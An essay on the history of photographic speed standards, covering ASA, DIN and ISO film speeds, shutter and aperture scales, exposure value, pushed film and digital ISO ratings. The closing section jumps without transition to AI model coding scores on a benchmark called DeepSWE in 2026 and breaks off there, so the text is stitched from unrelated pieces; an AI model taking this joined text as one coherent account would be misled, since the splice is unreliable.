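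One practical obstacle was that a tester has to measure two slopes to find the fractional gradient, and small errors in density become large errors in slope. *The Theory of the Photographic Process*, a standard textbook quoted in *speed point, 0.1 over base plus fog or 1/3 of gamma?*, says that these errors outweighed the method's theoretical advantage. A fixed density is far easier to find, but Jones had shown that it did not match people's judgement of prints.

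C. N. Nelson, who had worked with Jones, and a colleague named Simonds found a way around this. They measured hundreds of negative materials and found that the difference between the fixed-density speed and the fractional-gradient speed depended systematically on the average slope of the curve, so it would be the same for all films developed to the same contrast. Testers could then use the German speed point and still get a number that corresponded to Jones's excellent prints.

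The ASA's committees began drafting a new standard on this basis in 1957, partly to remove an obstacle to international agreement. The draft became PH2.5-1960, and most of it survives in ISO's *Photography* (1974), the first edition of the international standard ISO 6.

The tester exposes several strips of the same film identically, develops them for different times and plots a characteristic curve for each. On each curve, point m is where the density is 0.1 above base plus fog, the density of the film where no light has struck it. Point n is 1.3 log units to the right of m, at 20 times the exposure. The tester picks the strip on which n is 0.80 denser than m, with a tolerance of 0.05 either way, and reads off H, the exposure at m in lux-seconds. Two formulas turn H into an arithmetic speed S and a logarithmic speed S°:

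S = 0.8 / H

S° = 1 + 10 log₁₀(0.8 / H)

If H is 0.008 lux-seconds, S is 100 and S° is 1 + 20, or 21, so the film is ISO 100/21°. If H is 0.002 lux-seconds, S is 400 and S° is 1 + 26, or 27, so the film is ISO 400/27°. The faster film needs a quarter of the exposure, or two stops less, and its logarithmic speed is six degrees higher, three for each stop. The results are rounded to steps of a third of a stop, so a film sold as ISO 100 can have an H between about 0.0071 and 0.0089 lux-seconds.

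The contrast condition closes the loophole in DIN 4512. In the earlier example, two strips from one roll reached the speed point at 0.008 lux-seconds after six minutes of development and at 0.005 after twelve. If the density of the six-minute strip rises by 0.80 between m and n, that strip qualifies, and the film is ISO 100. The twelve-minute strip has a steeper curve, and its density might rise by 1.15. The condition would then rule out that strip, which the manufacturer would need in order to print 160 on the box.

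Two developing solutions can bring a film to the same contrast and still give it different speeds. In 1974, therefore, ISO also specified the solution's ingredients to a tenth of a gram, its temperature to within 0.3 of a degree of 20°C, and the method of stirring. The tester fastened the film to a strip of glass inside a vacuum flask, then tilted the flask up and down once a second while turning it about its axis every five seconds. Manufacturers could test their film in other solutions and publish the results, but they could not call them ISO speeds.

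A product's speed was based on at least twelve samples, taken in four sets about a month apart and, if possible, from different batches. But the samples came from the manufacturer's own plant or an accredited distributor, and ISO did not require an outside laboratory to test them. The safeguard against exaggerated speeds was that a competitor could repeat the test.

The second edition of the ISO standard, *Photography* (1993), kept the contrast condition but dropped the prescribed developing solution, because black-and-white film gives excellent results in several. One film can now have several ISO speeds, depending on how it is processed, and manufacturers have to make details of the process available. The ranking of two films can also change from one process to another. ISO noted that users often don't know how their film will be processed, and that manufacturers usually protect them from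 underexposure by quoting a conservative speed. During the Scheiner inflation, manufacturers had overstated film speeds.

### The doubling of 1960

The American revision had a more visible effect than the change of speed point. By the late 1950s many photographers thought the old safety factor did more harm than good. Overexposure makes negatives denser and grainier, which matters most for small film that needs a lot of enlargement, and it wastes the speed of a fast film. Some photographers routinely set their meters higher than the speed printed on the box, and some manufacturers quoted a second set of figures for the minimum correct exposure.

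The ASA therefore cut the safety factor to a narrow margin, and the speeds of black-and-white negative films roughly doubled. Most of the increase came from the new formula. On a film developed to the standard contrast, point m lies about one stop above the fractional-gradient point, so its exposure is about twice the old E. The new speed is therefore about 0.8/(2E), or 0.4/E, which is 1.6 times the old index of 0.25/E. The new development conditions probably account for much of the rest.

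The British film manufacturer Ilford announced its new numbers in a technical note, Ilford's *Revised Film Speed Meter Settings* (1960), and stressed that the films themselves had not changed. Its 35 mm films moved as follows:

| Film | Old ASA | New ASA | Old DIN | New DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 400 | 800 | 27° | 30° |
| HP3 | 200 | 400 | 24° | 27° |
| FP3 | 64 | 125 | 19° | 22° |
| Pan F | 25 | 50 | 15° | 18° |

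The note was a reply to Geoffrey Perry of Bishop's Stortford, who had bought a reload of HP3 and found 200 on the carton and 400 on the leaflet inside. He wrote to a photography magazine to ask which was right. Both were right, but under different editions of the standard. Perry could at least see the discrepancy, but a customer who compared an old box of HPS with a new box of HP3 would have found 400 on both and had no reason to suspect that one film was twice as fast as the other.

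Other manufacturers waited, so for a while an ASA number was of little use unless the buyer knew which edition of the standard it came from. Ilford added to the confusion by also doubling its British and German figures before either country had revised its standard, though it did label the new column "Meter Settings for minimum exposure". Germany revised its standard in 1961 and Britain in 1963.

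The changes are also visible on cameras. The exposure guide on the Tessina, a miniature camera introduced in 1957, matches 21° DIN with ASA 80, while later scales match 21 DIN with ASA 100.

### One standard by 1974, and the Soviet Union in 1987

After these revisions, the three countries measured nearly the same thing and differed mainly in how they wrote it down. British logarithmic numbers were nine degrees higher than German ones until 1971, when the two standards bodies changed the difference to ten. By the time ISO circulated its draft in October 1972, several countries had included the method's main features in their national standards.

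ISO published ISO 6 in February 1974. Eighteen countries had approved it, including the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union, and none had voted against it. The British standard of 1973 corresponded to it. The two-part speed number was a compromise that kept both existing scales. In ISO 100/21°, the 100 is the American number and the 21° is the German one, so people could keep using their meters and cameras with the number they knew. The standard used the German speed point, and its contrast condition linked that point to Jones's print judgements. It took more than thirty years from the first American standard to settle on a method both sides would use.

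The Soviet Union voted for ISO 6 but kept its own scale for another thirteen years. It had used Hurter and Driffield numbers as its official standard from 1928 until 1951, when it replaced them with GOST. The GOST scale was arithmetic, like the American one, but its speed point was at a density of 0.2 above base plus fog. An ISO 100 film was about GOST 90, and an ISO 400 film about GOST 350. Most negatives can tolerate a difference this small, which may be why the change took so long. On 1 January 1987 the Soviet Union brought GOST into line with the ISO scale.

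The agreement has lasted. The British, German, Dutch, Chinese and American standards are listed as identical to ISO 6, and ISO reconfirmed the 1993 edition in December 2023.

### Colour film

ISO could not use the same method for colour. A colour film has layers that respond to blue, green and red light, and its chemistry is designed for a particular process, so a test in one common solution would be a poor guide to the pictures people get. The colour standard therefore specifies the manufacturer's recommended process instead of the fixed contrast.

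For colour negative film, the tester follows ISO 5800, published in its second edition as ISO's *Photography* (1987). Each layer has its own characteristic curve, and the tester finds the exposure at which each reaches a density of 0.15 above its minimum. The calculation uses the green layer and the slowest layer:

H = √(H of the green layer × H of the slowest layer)

S = √2 / H

If the green layer needs 0.010 lux-seconds and the slowest layer, say red, needs 0.020, H is about 0.014 and the film is ISO 100. Including the slowest layer stops a manufacturer from getting a high speed rating from one fast layer while another is still underexposed.

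Slide film has its own standard, ISO 2240. The photographer looks at the film itself, so there is no printing stage to correct a mistake, and too much light is as harmful as too little. In the second edition, ISO's *Photography* (1994), the speed comes from the middle of the curve. The tester finds the two exposures that give densities of 0.20 and 2.00 above the minimum, multiplies these exposures and takes the square root. The speed is 10 divided by the result. ISO says the slope between the two points should fall within a certain range but, as with negative film, doesn't prescribe chemicals, times or temperatures.

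Two colour films marked ISO 100 may therefore have gone through different processes. Manufacturers have to make the details available, and a photographer should get the marked speed by using the recommended process, but can't rely on it with another. Colour negative film has wide latitude, and ISO expects an ISO 100 film to give satisfactory prints when exposed at any speed from 12 to 200. Manufacturers used this latitude in the 126 cartridge for simple cameras, where they might code an ISO 100 film as 64 so that it received extra light in the sun and gave better pictures in the shade.

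## How shutter and aperture markings moved to steps of two

A photographer who knows the speed of a film still has to set the shutter and the aperture. There is little evidence that old shutter markings differed between countries as film-speed scales did, though popular accounts sometimes say so. On a shutter dial, 50 meant a fiftieth of a second in both America and Europe, while a rating of 28 degrees Scheiner meant a different film speed in each.

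The closest thing to a conflict between national standards involves the German camera maker Leica. In Jay Moussy's Photrio forum thread, *When did shutter speeds move from 1/25, 1/50 ...*, one collector recalled that Leica distinguished "Continental" from "American" speeds, but didn't know if this was true. The same collector found in a Leica handbook that one model of the early 1950s had adopted American standard speeds, which ran from 1/25 to 1/1000 and included 1/75 and 1/200. The first Leica M3 cameras had 1/250 instead of 1/200, and no 1/75. The two sets of speeds offer different settings, but a photographer could use either without a conversion table.

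Makers within one country differed at least as much. The American Argus C-3 jumped from 1/100 to 1/300. Lyga criticises this step in *"scientific" vs "geometric" shutter speed designations* for being nowhere near a doubling. The Speed Graphic, also American, had many speeds in odd steps because the photographer set them by combining a spring tension with a slit width. But a Zenobia bought in Japan in 1952 had the same speeds as many German cameras.

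The usual older series was 1, 1/2, 1/5, 1/10, 1/25, 1/50, 1/100, 1/250 and 1/500 of a second. Its steps were uneven, as a comparison with the modern series shows:

| Older step | Ratio | Stops | Modern step | Ratio | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 to 1/25 | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1/15 to 1/30 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/25 to 1/50 | 2 | 1 | 1/30 to 1/60 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/50 to 1/100 | 2 | 1 | 1/60 to 1/125 | 2.08 | 1.06 |
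| 1/100 to 1/250 | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1/125 to 1/250 | 2 | 1 |

From 1 second to 1/500, the older series has three of these larger steps, and their extra thirds of a stop add up to one stop. The series therefore covers nine stops in eight steps, and a photographer who counted each step as one stop would be off by one stop.

The modern series is also slightly uneven. In *Why is the shutter speed sequence inaccurate by design?* (2000), a discussion on a large-format photography forum, Glenn Kroeger asks whether the jump from 1/8 to 1/15 came from the gear trains of mechanical shutters. The simpler explanation is rounding. The shutter standard, ISO's *Camera shutters* (2019), specifies exact halvings as the design targets, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64 and 1/128, and the rounded numbers 15, 30, 60 and 125 as their markings. A shutter marked 1/60 should therefore stay open for 1/64 of a second. The difference is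 never more than about a tenth of a stop.

### Rival aperture scales

Apertures had the opposite problem. Their scales did conflict, but most already went up in steps of one stop.

In 1881 the Photographic Society of Great Britain introduced the Uniform System, which numbered apertures by the exposure time they needed. It gave f/4 the number 1, and the number for any other aperture was

U.S. number = (f-number)² / 16

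So f/5.6 was U.S. 2, f/8 was U.S. 4 and f/11 was U.S. 8. A photographer who changed from 4 to 8 doubled the exposure time, with no need to square anything. By 1901 lens makers had tried at least four other systems of this kind. Each took a different aperture as its unit, and the two from the German firm Zeiss numbered the light passing through the lens, so that wider openings had higher numbers. The same two apertures would have had these numbers:

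| System | Aperture numbered 1 | Number for f/8 | Number for f/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform System | f/4 | 4 | 16 |
| Dallmeyer | f/3.16 | 6.4 | 26 |
| Continental International | f/10 | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| Zeiss, old | f/100 | 156 | 39 |
| Zeiss, new | f/50 | 39 | 10 |

The number 39 could mean f/8 or f/16, which are two stops apart, depending on which Zeiss system the lens maker had used.

The f-number won fairly quickly in Britain. C. H. Bothamley wrote in 1891 that all the best makers followed the Uniform System, but by 1895 John Hodges was reporting f-numbers on every well-made modern lens. By 1902 the Society itself had changed to f/4, f/5.6, f/8 and f/11.3. The f-number is a ratio of two lengths, so nobody has to agree on a unit. Its disadvantage is that comparing exposures requires squaring, but when the marks are a stop apart, the photographer can count them instead. Kodak still put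 U.S. numbers on many cameras in the 1920s. Anyone who reads the 4 on one of these cameras as f/4 is using f/8 and will give the film a quarter of the intended light.

Even after makers agreed on f-numbers, they did not all mark the same ones. Many European lenses had f/4.5, f/6.3 and f/9 where modern lenses have f/4, f/5.6 and f/8. The marks are almost exactly one stop apart in both series; for the European one, (6.3/4.5)² is 1.96 and (9/6.3)² is 2.04. But each European mark lets in about a third of a stop less light than the corresponding modern mark. The European numbers probably come from a Zeiss series that starts at f/50 and doubles the light at each step: f/35, f/25, f/17.7, f/12.5, f/8.8, f/6.25 and f/4.4.

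### Trading one setting for another

When each step on both scales doubles or halves the light, a photographer can keep the exposure the same by moving the shutter and aperture an equal number of steps in opposite directions. *Photographic Shutters* (Neblette, 1952), a textbook chapter that a later printing seems to have updated, gives the example of changing from 1/200 at f/2 to 1/100 at f/2.8. The exposure stays the same, but the smaller aperture brings more of the scene's depth into focus and the longer time blurs moving objects more.

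Equal steps also let a camera adjust one setting to match the other. If the marks on the shutter and aperture rings are equally far apart, Neblette explains, the maker can join the rings so that turning one turns the other. This works badly with the older speeds. If the rings are joined at 1/100 and f/8, moving them one mark gives 1/250 and f/5.6. The exposure time falls by a factor of 2.5, but the aperture lets in only twice as much light, so the film gets 80% of the exposure it should. After four marks, from 1/10 to 1/250, it gets 64%, which is about two-thirds of a stop too little. Makers could have corrected this by spacing the old speeds unevenly, but some speeds would then have fallen between two aperture marks.

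Errors of this size had begun to matter more. In a master's thesis at Boston University, *Shutter speed measurement techniques*, LaRue (1949) pointed out that photographers could rescue a black-and-white picture with half or double the right exposure by adjusting development and printing. Colour films such as Kodachrome tolerated much less error and cost more to waste. More photographers were also using photoelectric meters, which were of limited use if the actual shutter time did not match the dial.

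In the early 1950s, the German shutter maker Friedrich Deckel designed a system that coupled the shutter and aperture settings. According to Eckman's *Keppler's Vault 25*, it debuted on the Synchro-Compur shutter at the 1954 Photokina trade fair. The system gave each combination of shutter time and aperture a single number, the light value. The photographer read this number from a meter, set it on the camera, and then turned the joined rings to choose among the combinations that gave that exposure.

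Eckman, who has used about 30 of these cameras, finds many of them frustrating. On German models such as the Kodak Retina, a small lever locked the shutter and aperture rings together, and a photographer who stepped from sun into shade had to reset the light value first. The lock could also prevent the photographer from using a slow speed. At a light value of 15, a lens that closes only to f/22 allows nothing slower than 1/60. Most Japanese makers let the photographer override the lock by turning either ring. Cameras with built-in meters and automatic exposure had largely replaced the system by the early 1960s.

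Eckman thinks its more lasting effect was making the doubling series of shutter speeds standard on nearly every camera. The Photrio collectors' dates mostly fit this. Zeiss Ikon brought out the Contaflex in 1953 with the old speeds and soon changed to the new ones. Canon changed in 1954, and Topcon released one camera with each series in 1957. But Canon's 1954 camera had a focal-plane shutter, a moving slit just in front of the film, and makers could couple the rings only on shutters built into the lens, so coupling can't be the whole reason. A series that made it easier to trade one setting for the other was useful on any camera, and makers also had to match the new meters.

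For a while, meter makers had to serve owners of both kinds of camera. The Gossen Sixtomat X3 of 1954 had two time scales, one for each series. A contributor to the same Photrio thread describes a Weston Master IV that kept the old numbers but had unlabelled red blocks at 1/30, 1/60 and 1/125. No international standard forced the change, as ISO published the first edition of its shutter standard only in 1973, after most makers had switched.

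### Exposure value and the additive system

The light value, now usually called exposure value or EV, is a logarithm to base 2:

EV = log₂(N² / t)

N is the f-number and t is the exposure time in seconds. One second at f/1 gives 0. For f/16 at 1/125, N²/t is 256 × 125, or 32,000, and its base-2 logarithm is 14.97. With the exact time of 1/128, it would be 15. The pairs f/11 at 1/250 and f/8 at 1/500 also come to about 15.

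Raising the exposure value (EV) by 1 reduces the light reaching the film by one stop, if the scene stays the same. The number describes only the camera's settings, while the exposure also depends on the scene's brightness. With ISO 100 film, a typical scene needs about EV 15 in full sun and about EV 12 under heavy overcast. With ISO 400 film, both numbers go up by two.

The American film-speed standard of 1960 proposed treating brightness and film speed in the same way. The Additive System of Photographic Exposure, or APEX, turned all four quantities into logarithms to base 2, so that photographers could add them instead of multiplying and dividing:

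aperture value + time value = brightness value + speed value

Both sides equal the exposure value. The aperture value is log₂(N²), which is 8 at f/16, and the time value is log₂(1/t), which is about 7 at 1/125 second. A film of ASA 100 has a speed value of about 5, and a sunlit scene has a brightness value of about 10. The photographer adds 10 and 5 to get 15, chooses f/16, and subtracts 8 to get a time value of 7, or 1/125 second. For a film of ASA 200, the speed value is 6, the total is 16, and the time at f/16 becomes 1/250 second.

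The sums were easy, but they required dials marked 7 and 8 instead of 1/125 and f/16, and makers of consumer cameras never adopted such dials. By the late 1960s many cameras had built-in meters, which made the sums unnecessary. Some of the notation survives. Canon still labels two exposure modes Av and Tv, for aperture value and time value, and the Exif format, which digital cameras use to record their settings, includes APEX values.

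### How far shutters missed their markings

Checking a shutter against its marking requires deciding what the marked time refers to. The blades of a shutter inside a lens take time to open and close, and they block part of the light as they move. Neblette describes a shutter that takes 2.25 milliseconds to open, stays fully open for 0.5 and takes another 2.25 to close. Some light gets through for 5 milliseconds, or 1/200 of a second, but the film receives only as much as it would if the shutter opened and closed instantly and stayed open for 2.75 milliseconds, or about 1/364 of a second. This shorter time is called the effective time. The difference is proportionally smaller at longer settings, because only the fully open period gets longer.

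LaRue measured a Speed Graphic at its 1/50 setting by shining light through the shutter onto a photocell and displaying the signal on an oscilloscope as a trace of 2,000 dots a second. The shutter took 6 dots to open, stayed fully open for 36 and took 5 to close, a total of 47 dots, or about 1/43 of a second. The effective time was about 1/49 at full aperture and 1/46 with the aperture at half its full area, which was the condition the American Standards Association used. The marking was therefore almost exact for the effective time at full aperture, but about a fifth of a stop out for the total time.

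Other shutters were less accurate. LaRue found that the shutter on a fairly new Zeiss camera in excellent condition ran clearly slower than its markings, and the speeds of a new Speed Graphic also differed from those on its dial. These are too few cameras to show how common such errors were, but they show that a shutter could be quite inaccurate without being old or worn.

Photographers could roughly check their shutter speeds without instruments. Neblette suggests giving one piece of film 20 exposures at 1/200 second, a second piece 10 at 1/100, a third 5 at 1/50 and a fourth a single exposure at 1/10. If all four have the same density after development, the speeds are at least consistent with one another. The test relies on many short exposures having the same effect as one long one, which Neblette admits is not strictly true.

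ISO uses the effective time at the centre of the picture, and its target is an error of no more than 0.3 of a stop at 1/125 and longer, or 0.45 at shorter times. In seconds, this allows:

| Marking | Exact time | Shortest within target | Longest within target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 | 1/32 | 1/39 | 1/26 |
| 1/125 | 1/128 | 1/158 | 1/104 |
| 1/500 | 1/512 | 1/699 | 1/375 |

The standard also allows the step between neighbouring settings to vary by 0.45 of a stop either way at the longer times, so a nominal one-stop step can be anything from 0.55 to 1.45 stops. The old step from 1/10 to 1/25 was 1.32 stops, which is within this range. The new markings were evenly spaced, but a shutter could meet the standard with actual steps as uneven as the old ones.

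These are targets, and ISO states that they are not a general inspection standard, because a cheap camera may reasonably have looser tolerances than an expensive one. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2024.

Aperture markings have tolerances too. A specification for motion-picture lenses in the *Journal of the Society of Motion Picture Engineers* allowed a 5% error in aperture diameter, so a lens marked f/8 could be anywhere from f/7.6 to f/8.4, an error of about 0.14 of a stop. The f-number also doesn't account for light that the glass absorbs or reflects. A lens that passes 75% of the light at f/2 is only as bright as a perfect lens at f/2.3, so cinematographers often use T-stops, which are f-numbers corrected for this loss.

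Rounding film speed to thirds of a stop adds another error, because the printed speed can differ from the measured one by up to a sixth of a stop. If the shutter is off by 0.3 of a stop, the most its target allows, the aperture by 0.14 and the film by 0.17, all in the same direction, the exposure can be about 0.6 of a stop from the one the photographer set.

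## Speed ratings outside the standard: pushed film and digital cameras

Errors of half a stop or so were small compared with the underexposure that some photographers chose. Around 1950, amateurs began leaving film in the developing solution for ten hours instead of ten minutes. Photographers call it pushing when they give film less light than its speed requires and develop it longer to compensate. A typical enthusiast would load an ASA 50 film, set the meter to 500, develop the film overnight and show off a strip of printable negatives. Camera clubs and photographic magazines argued bitterly over how much speed the film had really gained.

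An article from 1960, which the website Photomemorabilia reproduces, breaks the gain into three factors. Overnight development made the film 2 to 2.5 times as fast, though it fogged the negatives and spoiled them in other ways. Subjects with a narrow range of tones could manage with half the exposure. The last factor was the ASA's old safety margin of 2.5. Together these come to

2.5 × 2 × 2.5 = 12.5

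A tenfold claim was therefore possible, and the article's author called such claims "genuine - but misleading".

The claims were misleading because only the first factor came from the long development. With the same easy subject, a photographer could have set the meter to 250, developed the film for the usual ten minutes and still got printable negatives. Developing it overnight gained about one more stop. The claims also became less impressive in 1960, when the ASA cut the safety factor and the same film became ASA 100. A meter setting of 500 was then only five times its official speed.

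### Films made for pushing

Kodak and Ilford later sold films designed for this treatment. Kodak's T-Max P3200 and Ilford's Delta 3200 are black-and-white films with measured speeds of only about 800 to 1000. Kodak Alaris' *TMAX P3200* (2018), a Q&A from the company then selling the film, says that the P stands for push and that the nominal speed is 800, so the film needs two stops of pushing to reach 3200. Kodak's description on the website of the retailer Glazer's Camera gives a nominal speed of 1000 in Kodak's T-MAX developing solutions and 800 in its other black-and-white ones.

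Both companies could use the number 3200 honestly because a film's exposure index (EI) can differ from its speed. The contrast condition limits how far a tester can develop film when measuring its ISO speed, but a manufacturer can recommend any EI it thinks will work.

Ilford's *Delta 3200 Professional* (2025) lists an ISO speed of 1000/31°, measured in Ilford's ID-11 developer at 20°C, and a recommended meter setting of EI 3200/36. Ilford expects good pictures at any setting from 400 to 6400, and allows settings up to 25,000 if the photographer makes test exposures first. Ilford says it based the recommended range on a practical evaluation of the film, not on "foot speed", the speed at the toe of the curve, which the ISO test measures. Kodak also uses exposure indexes in its P3200 data sheet, and advises shooting a test roll at the two highest, 12,500 and 25,000.

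For each meter setting, Ilford recommends a different development time. In undiluted ID-11 at 20°C, the times are:

| Meter setting (EI) | 400 | 800 | 1600 | 3200 | 6400 | 12,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 7 | 8 | 9½ | 10½ | 13 | 17 |

The longer development times make the middle and bright tones dense enough to print, but they add little detail where the film received almost no light. By the ISO formula, a film of speed 1000 reaches its speed point at 0.8/1000, or 0.0008 lux-seconds. A shadow that gets exactly this much light when the meter is set to 1000 gets only 0.00025 lux-seconds at 3200, and most of its detail disappears. But the photographer can use a shutter time less than a third as long, which may prevent a blurred picture.

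These films do have an advantage over ordinary film. TJ Mooney of Kodak told The Phoblographer, a photography website, that P3200 gives better shadow detail at 3200 than 400-speed films pushed by three stops. This is plausible, since P3200 has to be pushed only two stops. But the names exaggerate the difference in speed. A buyer who sees 3200 on one box and 400 on another might expect the first film to be eight times as fast, but its measured speed is only 2 to 2.5 times as high.

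Some shops confuse exposure index with ISO speed, which the manufacturers keep separate. The Photographers' Gallery's product page, *Ilford Delta 3200 120 Film*, correctly gives an exposure index of 3200 and an ISO speed of 1000, but then lists the "Native ISO" as 3200. CineStill's *Delta 3200 Professional Black and White Negative Film, 120 Roll* lists a nominal sensitivity of ISO 3200/36°. The retailer Photogear advertises Kodak's film as "ISO 3200/36° in Standard Process". A customer misled by this could ruin pictures by exposing the film at 3200 and then asking a laboratory for normal development instead of a two-stop push.

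### Five ways to rate a digital camera

A photographer normally chooses one speed for a whole roll of film, but can change a digital camera's ISO setting for every picture. The sensor's own response to light stays the same. The setting changes how much the camera amplifies or brightens the signal, and how much exposure its automatic controls give.

In *ISO-less?*, Dietz and Eberhart tested how much the ISO setting affects the picture. They took one picture with a Sony A7 at ISO 1600 and another at ISO 100 with an exposure suited to 1600, which left it four stops too dark. When they brightened the second picture on a computer, the two looked essentially identical. Of the 19 cameras they tested, eight Canon compacts behaved like this across their whole range. The other 11 showed visible differences in noise, colour or fine detail, and the higher setting did not always give the better picture.

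It was therefore unclear what an ISO number on a camera should measure. ISO published its first standard on this, ISO 12232, in 1998. ISO (1998) pointed out that severely underexposed film usually has tonal errors that nobody can correct, whereas a digital camera can give acceptable pictures over a range of exposures. To prevent confusion, it defined one number as the camera's ISO speed and gave the range separately.

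The third edition, by ISO (2019), keeps the numbers in line with film. It defines the exposure index of a picture as

EI = 10 / H

where H is the average exposure at the sensor in lux-seconds. At EI 100 the average exposure is 0.1 lux-seconds, and a photographer should end up with about the same shutter and aperture settings as with ISO 100 film. A manufacturer then has five ways of deciding which index belongs to a camera setting:

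| Method | What determines the number |
|---|---|
| Saturation-based speed | The least exposure that turns bright areas pure white |
| Noise-based speed, excellent quality | The exposure at which the signal is 40 times the noise |
| Noise-based speed, acceptable quality | The exposure at which the signal is 10 times the noise |
| Standard output sensitivity (SOS) | The exposure that gives a set mid-grey in the finished picture |
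| Recommended exposure index (REI) | The manufacturer's own choice |

The saturation-based speed is

S = 78 / H(sat)

If the sensor reaches its limit at 0.78 lux-seconds, the speed is 100. An average tone then gets 0.1 lux-seconds, about an eighth of the limit, which leaves half a stop for reflections brighter than white paper.

The noise-based speeds measure how little light the camera can work with. Noise is the speckle that becomes obvious in dark pictures. The two ratios came from people's judgements of pictures at a normal viewing distance, so these speeds are the closest digital equivalent to Jones's print experiments. The manufacturer reports the speed for excellent quality as the ISO speed if it is higher than the saturation-based speed, because extra exposure would not make the picture visibly better. Otherwise, the manufacturer reports the saturation-based speed.

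Standard output sensitivity depends on the processed picture:

SOS = 10 / H(sos)

H(sos) is the exposure that produces mid-grey, which is 118 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With plain processing, this is 18% of the exposure that saturates the sensor. For the sensor above, that is about 0.14 lux-seconds, so the SOS is about 71, while the saturation-based speed of the same camera at the same setting is 100.

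The manufacturer can change the SOS without changing the sensor. If the camera brightens the middle tones so that 0.05 lux-seconds is enough for mid-grey, the SOS becomes 200 while the saturation-based speed stays at 100. A photographer who follows the higher number gives the sensor less light, so bright clouds keep more detail but the shadows are noisier.

Under the 2019 edition, manufacturers must also state whether the number is for daylight or tungsten light. If they depart from the standard's conditions for temperature, white balance, file compression or other settings, they must list the conditions they used.

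### Why the industry chose the two flexible methods

The Japanese camera industry's trade body, the Camera and Imaging Products Association (CIPA), published SOS and REI in 2004 as the standard DC-004. According to Kerr, who writes tutorials on camera technology, CIPA recommended them as replacements for the ISO speed, and ISO accepted them in 2006 as alternatives. Under DC-004, camera makers use one of these two methods rather than the other three.

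CIPA calls DC-004 unenforceable, though some accounts describe it as binding on Japanese makers. CIPA recommends the standard to its members and to other camera makers worldwide to avoid confusing consumers. The Exif format also lets a camera record in each picture file which of the two methods its speed number comes from.

There were good technical reasons to add new methods. The 1998 methods did not account for compression that discards some of the picture data, as JPEG does, so makers could not apply them to cameras that saved only JPEG files. SOS solved this by measuring the JPEG picture itself.

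SOS does not work with multi-zone metering, in which the camera measures several parts of the scene and varies how much each one counts. Such a camera might give extra exposure to a face against a bright window, so the exposure has no fixed relation to the scene's average brightness. Of the five methods, makers can use only REI for this kind of metering or for files that don't use the standard colour encoding.

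Raw files are also hard to rate. They hold the sensor's data before the camera turns it into a picture, so the photographer's software determines how bright the picture will be. ISO (2020) added an optional measure for this, encoding-relative sensitivity, which is 10 divided by the exposure that comes out as mid-grey after processing. The software can recalculate it when the photographer changes the processing.

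In its guideline on camera specifications, ISO (2025) argues more generally for flexibility. It says that fixed numerical requirements would slow technical progress and limit customers' choice, while shared definitions help customers compare cameras. It therefore says makers should give the figures for a camera's factory settings first, and describe the settings and test conditions behind any others. This is a good argument for letting makers build cameras with different speeds, but a weaker one for REI, because a shared definition does little to help customers compare cameras if it lets each maker choose the number.

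### Marked and measured speeds

The testing company DXOMARK measures a camera's ISO speed from its raw files, before any JPEG processing. *DxOMark ISO Sensitivities* (Claff, 2014) compared these measurements with the settings marked on the cameras. Most cameras measured lower than marked, typically by a third of a stop, so a setting of 400 would measure about 320. Measurement error probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Imatest, which makes camera-testing software, puts the accuracy of its own speed measurements at about 10%, or a seventh of a stop.

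Some gaps are larger. A contributor to the forum thread *How does Olympus get away with this?* reads DXOMARK's graphs as showing a gap of about a quarter of a stop for the Canon 70D and a full stop for the Olympus E-M5. The contributor also quotes DXOMARK's explanation that makers leave some headroom so photographers can recover detail in very bright areas. Claff suspects the same and doubts that makers are conspiring to falsify the numbers.

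Their explanation fits how the standard works. DXOMARK calculates a saturation-based speed, while the number on the camera is usually an SOS or REI. With plain processing, a camera with an SOS of 400 would have a saturation-based speed of about 570. If it measures 320 instead, its maker has left about 0.8 of a stop more headroom than plain processing would, and the marked 400 can still be a correct SOS.

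The gaps make cameras harder to compare. Kasson (2018), a blogger who tests cameras, compared the lowest normal ISO settings of the Sony a7R III and the Nikon D850. The marked settings were two-thirds of a stop apart, but the measured difference was only a third of a stop. He tested one camera of each model with one exposure each, and doubted that asking which ISO setting is more accurate means much. In another post, Kasson suggested calibrating each camera's settings against its raw files before comparing cameras in low light.

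Differences in measured speed can also affect rankings. PetaPixel's *This is Why the Canon 1D X Mark III Scored so Badly* explains why that camera did worse than its predecessor in DXOMARK's tests. The two performed very similarly at equal measured speeds, but the older model did better at its lowest setting, in the best conditions.

Buyers lost little when taking pictures, because a third of a stop is close to the error that ISO's target allows for a shutter, and a digital photographer can look at the picture and try again. A photographer with a separate light meter can set it to the camera's speed rating and get a picture of roughly the expected brightness.

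Buyers choosing a camera for dim light needed to know how noisy the pictures would be, and neither SOS nor REI measures noise. The noise-based speeds do, but makers have rarely used them for consumer cameras and have instead advertised ever higher maximum settings. In 2016 Nikon's D5 went up to the equivalent of ISO 3,280,000, although the standard defined no speed above 10,000 until 2019.

Williams, who worked at Kodak, had complained about such claims in *Debunking of Specsmanship*. He compared makers' boasts about resolution, speed and dynamic range to the cries of market traders, and hoped that ISO's performance standards would let people support or refute those boasts. ISO did provide a test relating speed to noise, but it also let makers choose other methods. Buyers who want to compare cameras in low light therefore depend on independent testers, much as photographers in the 1930s depended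 on Weston.

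## Coding scores at four model launches in September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, four AI companies released new models and published their scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) warned that someone who saw only such numbers might think Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was far behind. The scores came from separate tests, and the companies published only some of the settings.

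### How DeepSWE works

The startup Datacurve released the coding benchmark DeepSWE in May 2026. The leading models had similar scores on an older benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that their scores on DeepSWE were much further apart, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. As Epoch AI explains, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. The model works in a container without internet access, and a hand-written script then checks how the finished program behaves.

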